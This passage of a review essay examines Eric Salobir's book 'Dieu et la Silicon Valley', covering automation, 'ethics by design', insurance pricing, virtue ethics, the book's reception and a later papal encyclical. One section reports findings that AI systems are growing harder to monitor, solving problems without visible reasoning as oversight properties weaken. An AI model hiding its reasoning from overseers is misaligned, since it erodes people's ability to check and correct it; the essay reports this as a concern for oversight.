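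Salobir wants machines to bring "empowerment" at work instead of "replacement", assisting employees rather than taking their jobs (p. 120). Otherwise, he foresees a society in which designers, creators and artists keep the privilege of working while robots and AI replace the rest (p. 122). He would also reconsider the standing of indispensable but badly paid occupations (pp. 116-122). The aim is humane, but a tool that assists one worker often replaces others. If a program helps one translator do the work of three, it replaces two of her colleagues. An employer could therefore follow Salobir's principle and still cut most of the staff. Someone would have to decide who gets the time or money saved, which is perhaps why Salobir speaks here of "another social contract" (p. 122).

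He also asks for "ethics by design" (p. 200), meaning that designers should deal with moral problems while building a system, not after selling it. For the hospital program, this might mean hiding the risk score until the doctor has recorded his own opinion, which would keep him in practice and show how often he changes his mind to match the score. Designers would still have to decide whose ethics to build in. A hospital manager might want the program to keep beds free, while a patient might want it to err on the side of caution.

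Optic's research programme with large European and Canadian insurers (p. 221) shows why good design is not always enough. If 100 people buy health insurance and ten of them will each need treatment costing €10,000, everyone can pay €1,000 as long as nobody knows which ten. If an AI identifies them perfectly, an insurer can charge those ten €10,000 each and the others almost nothing. The AI's predictions would be accurate and unprejudiced, but the insurance would no longer protect the ten from the cost of their treatment, and only a decision to share that cost could restore the protection.

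Salobir therefore says that the whole of society must be involved in choosing "a model of solidarity and shared values". He describes insurers as aware of their responsibilities and keen to help define a framework that respects individuals (p. 221). Their knowledge is useful, but they have money at stake, so they should not have the last word on the framework.

### The machines since 2020

In the introduction Salobir calls the fear of autonomous AIs a holy terror (p. 11), and in chapter 5 he puts super-powerful AIs on the lift's next floor, under the heading "2050?" (p. 64). That date already looks late for some kinds of work. METR, an evaluation organisation, published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) in November, reporting rapid improvement in the abilities that matter for AI research. METR rates a task's difficulty by how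 long people take to finish it. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the length of task that leading models could complete doubled every four months in METR's original results, and gains continue on tasks whose success a computer can check. Salobir's worry about giving outsized powers to "moronic" AIs (p. 60) therefore no longer describes the leading systems well, though a capable system can still be a bad judge. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the evaluations that models designed for them useful, and that the models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results support Salobir's wish to keep human judgement in charge, at least for now.

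Salobir's concern about control has become more pressing. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that developers cannot guarantee that AI agents will behave as intended. Models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, which leaves overseers less to inspect. In the technical paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some of the properties that make oversight possible are weakening faster than they had expected. Salobir's image of a lift without an emergency button therefore fits better than it did, while his description of technologies as servants fits less well. His argument about responsibility also extends further, because developers now commonly use one AI to monitor another, and a human supervisor may need the courage to oppose the recommendations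 of two algorithms.

### Virtues for believers and others

In his conclusion, Salobir turns from institutions to character and argues for virtue ethics, which starts from what a good person is like rather than from rules or results (pp. 287-288). This suits his subject because prudence can guide a person in new situations, including those created by future machines for which nobody can yet write rules. It also fits what he told Rossier. Players who are fair only when the referee is watching lack a virtue, and if small choices prepare us for large ones, they do so because virtues grow with practice.

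Salobir puts the virtues of faith, hope and charity first. He proposes a "biblical approach" marked by a "superabundance of good" as the ethical basis for a world society. To guarantee that our creations are fully human, he would follow Christ "from creation to redemption" rather than rely on an account of human nature (pp. 287-288). Readers who accepted the sacred as common ground on page 22 may feel that he has since moved to specifically Christian ground. He had told them in the introduction that faith is intimate, that ethics is everyone's business, and that he was not trying to evangelise them (pp. 18-19).

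The ending can be read generously, as a Dominican's reasons for defending priceless things that an atheist could defend for different reasons. In chapter 3, Salobir wants technology executives to hear from people who have faith, "not necessarily because they believe in God" but because they believe in humanity (p. 51). Hope and charity, like faith, have everyday versions.

But Catholics traditionally regard faith and the other theological virtues as gifts from God, not as habits acquired by practice. Salobir's point about small choices therefore supports courage, prudence and justice much better than it supports faith. The doctor also needs those three virtues when he disagrees with the program, and he can have them without believing in God. Salobir may mean that only Christ can guarantee the humanity of what we make, in which case he is asking atheists for more than a shared sense of the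 sacred. Or he may mean only that Christ is his own reason for caring about it, and then the rest of his programme does not depend on the last two pages.

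## How was the book received?

Published responses to *Dieu et la Silicon Valley* are hard to find. The only detailed review that is easy to find is Gautier Bergeret's reading study. There are also interviews with Salobir and a one-line entry on a reading list. *La Croix*, *La Vie*, *Études*, *Esprit* or the Catholic websites Aleteia and cath.ch may have reviewed the book, but no such review is easy to find. A favourable review on Aleteia would be weaker evidence of how the book was received, since Bergeret reports that Salobir sits on its board.

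This record is too thin to show whether the book succeeded or failed. French bookshops closed in mid-March 2020, the month the book came out, and newspapers soon had other news to cover. The number of reviews also doesn't show how well a book sold.

### A reading from the order's own circle

Bergeret wrote his study in January 2022 for the website of the French lay Dominicans, members of the Dominican family who are not friars or nuns. He seems to have meant it for people who wanted to discuss the book. He first refers them to two passages of *Fratelli Tutti*, Pope Francis's 2020 encyclical on human fraternity, and to a video. He then reorganizes Salobir's material around four questions: whether people are the masters or the slaves of technology, whether they are building a paradise or a hell, what a human being is, and whether people act with God or without him. The study suggests that a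 Catholic reader found the book good for discussion, but it doesn't show how many groups discussed it.

The reviewer praises the book warmly, calling it "teeming" with ideas, questions and science-fiction references, and says it resonated with him. He finds the chapters from the seventh onwards fascinating, short and punchy, and urges readers to go straight to them. He also says that pages 275-276, on space, contain all the questions that once made him give up a leading aerospace engineering school.

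The book's highest and least convincing praise comes from Bergeret. Salobir compares biblical prophets with today's whistleblowers (p. 49), and Bergeret concludes that Salobir, having sounded the alarm, is "the prophet we were waiting for". But Bergeret also says whistleblowers need courage because they risk being ignored, attacked by the public or disparaged by elites. Salobir may be right about technology, but he ran few of these risks because he was speaking to powerful people who had invited him. By Bergeret's own account he advises the head of Salesforce, and in February 2021 he joined the Conseil national du numérique, which advises the French government on digital policy.

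Bergeret warns that his summary is far from complete, and that he will probably highlight minor ideas and pass over important ones. This is modest of him, but if a careful and friendly reader cannot be sure which ideas matter most, Salobir has perhaps not made it clear enough.

Bergeret says that Salobir sorts the promises made for each technology from the certain to the impossible. A more serious gap in Bergeret's review is that it includes none of these verdicts. He thinks listing them would be pointless and recommends the chapters instead. The fullest review of the book therefore leaves its central method almost untested. Readers cannot learn from it whether Salobir thinks mind uploading is unlikely or impossible, or whether his reasons are good.

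### Seven hopes, with reservations

Bergeret comes closest to criticism when he points out that Salobir gives no precise example of Europe's lead on ethical questions, which Salobir calls heartening (p. 114). This lead is the third of seven "glimmers of hope" that Bergeret lists as things people can already build on.

Bergeret then gives two examples from the EU. The first is the General Data Protection Regulation, which gives people some control over their personal data. He admits that it does not directly address the great changes new technologies bring. The second is the European Commission's April 2021 proposal to ban live facial recognition, with exceptions for cases such as kidnappings, murders and terrorist threats. Europe's data protection authorities wanted a complete ban.

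Salobir could not have used the second example, but he could easily have used the first, since the regulation had applied for almost two years when his book appeared. Because both examples are laws, they support only the narrower claim that Europe was ahead in regulating technology. They do not show that European companies behaved better or that European engineers thought harder about what they were making.

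Bergeret is blunter about the fifth hope, "ethics by design" (p. 200). He compares it to "privacy by design", a principle found in the data protection regulation and also, he says, in the publicity of technology companies that want to appear to respect something besides their share price. He asks whether ethics by design really exists, because he has never heard of it.

Taken literally, this objection is weak, since something can exist without Bergeret having heard of it. The comparison with privacy is more damaging. A regulator can fine a company that breaks the law by ignoring privacy when it designs a product. In 2020 no comparable law specified what a European company had to do to make a product ethical by design, so almost any company could claim to have done it, and Salobir needed to say who would check such claims.

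Bergeret also qualifies the first hope, that the ecological crisis allows human beings to say "we" for the first time (pp. 21 and 280). He notes that the horror of the Second World War had already made people aware of their common humanity and their vulnerability to modern weapons, and had led to the creation of the United Nations. This seems right, though Salobir could reply that the war divided people into enemies while a damaged climate threatens everyone. Nuclear weapons also threatened everyone, and people knew this long before they worried about the climate.

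Two of the other hopes have little support. Bergeret takes the seventh, President Macron's "Tech for Good" initiative, from an interview with Salobir, so it doesn't count in the book's favor. The initiative brought together the heads of large international companies and asked them to commit to practices that would help build a fairer society. The sixth is Optic's research with insurers. Bergeret agrees that the problem is real, noting that people who have recovered from a serious illness often find it much harder to get insurance, but he relies on Salobir's word that the insurers have good intentions.

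He is most fully persuaded by the fourth hope, that machines will assist workers instead of replacing them. He says he shares Salobir's economic reasoning exactly (pp. 116-122), including the conclusion that society should rethink the standing of essential but badly paid jobs. He supports this conclusion by citing the first lockdown, when everyone depended on cashiers, delivery drivers, teachers and care workers. The example is good, and Salobir could not have used it because his book had already gone to press. It shows that these workers are indispensable, but not that employers will therefore pay them more or choose not to automate their jobs.

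The remaining hope concerns the billionaires. Bergeret repeats Salobir's view that they are neither vampires nor choirboys, and twice calls this a piece of luck. He does note that former technology executives who regret their work have not necessarily spent their millions repairing the harm. Yet he mentions Salobir's links with Reid Hoffman and Marc Benioff only as part of an impressive career, and never asks whether these links might have softened the book. An outsider would probably have asked. Because Bergeret had no wish to find fault, his few reservations deserve more weight than his praise.

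### Did it reach readers without faith?

Salobir wanted to reach readers of no particular religion. Bergeret thinks he therefore included few references to the Bible and Christian tradition, so that these readers would not suspect evangelism and stop reading. Bergeret counts references to the Tower of Babel, the golden calf, Augustine, Pascal, Pope Francis, one Old Testament prophet and a letter or two of Saint Paul.

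But Bergeret himself, a sympathetic Catholic, finds a strongly religious purpose in the book. He says Salobir wants to give technologies a meaning and "touch the Divine", and so to reconcile Silicon Valley with God. He argues that this is why the title has "and" instead of "or". Salobir describes his aim more cautiously and denies trying to convert anyone (pp. 18-19).

No review by an atheist is known, so it is unclear whether an atheist would read the book the same way. Such a review would be the best test of Salobir's claim that people can share a sense of the sacred without sharing a faith.

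### The author as the story

The Fribourg newspaper *La Liberté* published a long interview with Salobir on its religion page on 2 October 2021, a year and a half after the book came out. The occasion was his visit to Fribourg that Thursday, rather than the book. He had come for a round table at the school of engineering and architecture on the place of human beings in the digital age.

Rossier, who interviewed Salobir, introduced him as a priest, a geek, a science-fiction fan, a former economist (he had in fact been a banker), the director of a foundation and the book's author. The headline was about putting the human being at the heart of digitisation, and the line above it described Salobir as pleading for ethical reflection on new technologies. This describes his aims fairly but makes him sound less political than he is. In his first answer, he asked for these technologies to enter political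 debate at once.

Only one of Rossier's eight questions mentions the book. It concerns Salobir's scepticism about the transhumanist promise of immortality, which Rossier evidently found the book's most newsworthy idea. Another question, about machines in war, the courts and hospitals, covers subjects also in the book. Rossier presses Salobir on whether people can really delegate a decision to kill or imprison someone to a robot, and remarks that the Church's interest in technology may seem surprising. He does not ask about Salobir's friends in the industry, and he introduces the question about the foundation by saying that it plays a key role.

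Rossier's interview shows what Salobir thinks but does much less to test whether he is right, because a journalist with eight questions and one page seldom has room to argue. Salobir's answers do differ from the book in one revealing way. He told Rossier that the political debate should take place in the light of "Judeo-Christian" anthropology and ethics, whereas in his introduction he had looked for something that Christians, Muslims and atheists could all hold sacred (pp. 21-22). Many atheists would accept most of the ethics but might not like the label, and Muslims could reasonably ask whether it includes them.

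According to Bergeret, Salobir also gave interviews and wrote articles about the pandemic. He argued that lockdown had sped up the move of work and daily life online, worsened inequalities and exposed the fragility of an economy with very long supply chains. He added that people need time to make a technology their own and to develop a culture of using it well. These remarks update the book, but they are Salobir's own and not a response to it.

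The shortest recommendation, a single sentence on an undated reading list, comes from GESDA, a Geneva foundation that tries to anticipate scientific advances and their effects on diplomacy. GESDA describes the book as a spiritual and moral look at immortality, AI and robotics by a "Dominican geek" familiar with both Rome and San Francisco. The neighbouring titles are a guide to inclusive growth, whose authors include Melinda Gates, and a book on geopolitics in an age of environmental change. GESDA evidently thought the book would interest people who work on science policy. The recommendation doesn't show whether anyone at the foundation agreed with the book, and it leaves out politics, Salobir's main remedy.

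Both *La Liberté* and GESDA call Salobir a geek, as he does himself in the book (p. 18). Journalists had noticed the appealing contrast between the friar and the gadgets well before 2020. Cassini reported in her 2018 profile for *Le Monde* that several hundred guests had come to hear him in Paris that January, alongside Hoffman and Google's finance chief, Ruth Porat. Some of the later attention may therefore be due more to his reputation than to anything he wrote. GESDA also treats his familiarity with the Bay Area as a qualification, whereas Cassini had wondered whether he was too close to it.

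Pièces et main d'œuvre, a French group that campaigns against new technologies, hosts a copy of Cassini's profile. It adds no comment, so the page is not a criticism of Salobir or of his book, which had not yet come out.

### A later papal text on the same ground

Pope Leo XIV took up several of Salobir's subjects in *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical on protecting the human person in the age of AI, which he signed on 15 May 2026. There is no sign that the book influenced it. *La doctrine de Léon XIV sur l'IA lue par le jésuite* (Gressani, 2026) is an interview about the encyclical with Antonio Spadaro, a Jesuit who had advised Pope Francis. In the passages that Spadaro quotes, Leo describes transhumanism and related movements as an "archipelago" of ideas that share a dream of surpassing human limits (§ 116). He answers that an "infinite distance" separates human nature from the life of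 God, and that only God's gift of himself can cross it (§ 127). Salobir also turns from human limits to God, but he relies on the claim that being finite makes us human. Leo's answer avoids the awkward implication that a very long life would make people less human, although it will persuade only those who believe in grace. Leo is also more demanding about power. According to Spadaro, he denies that AI is morally neutral (§ 104), criticises the concentration of power in private multinational companies (§ 95), and says that patents and algorithms must not remain in a few hands (§ 67). Salobir wavers on neutrality and has more confidence in the good intentions of the people who own the technology. Leo also makes more specific demands than Salobir does in his introduction, including legal age limits for access to digital devices (§ 142) and effective human control over any decision to kill (§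 200). Yet he shares Salobir's willingness to talk to the industry. Christopher Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, sat on the platform when the Vatican presented the encyclical, and Spadaro took this to mean that the Church was speaking with Silicon Valley's most thoughtful people rather than against them.
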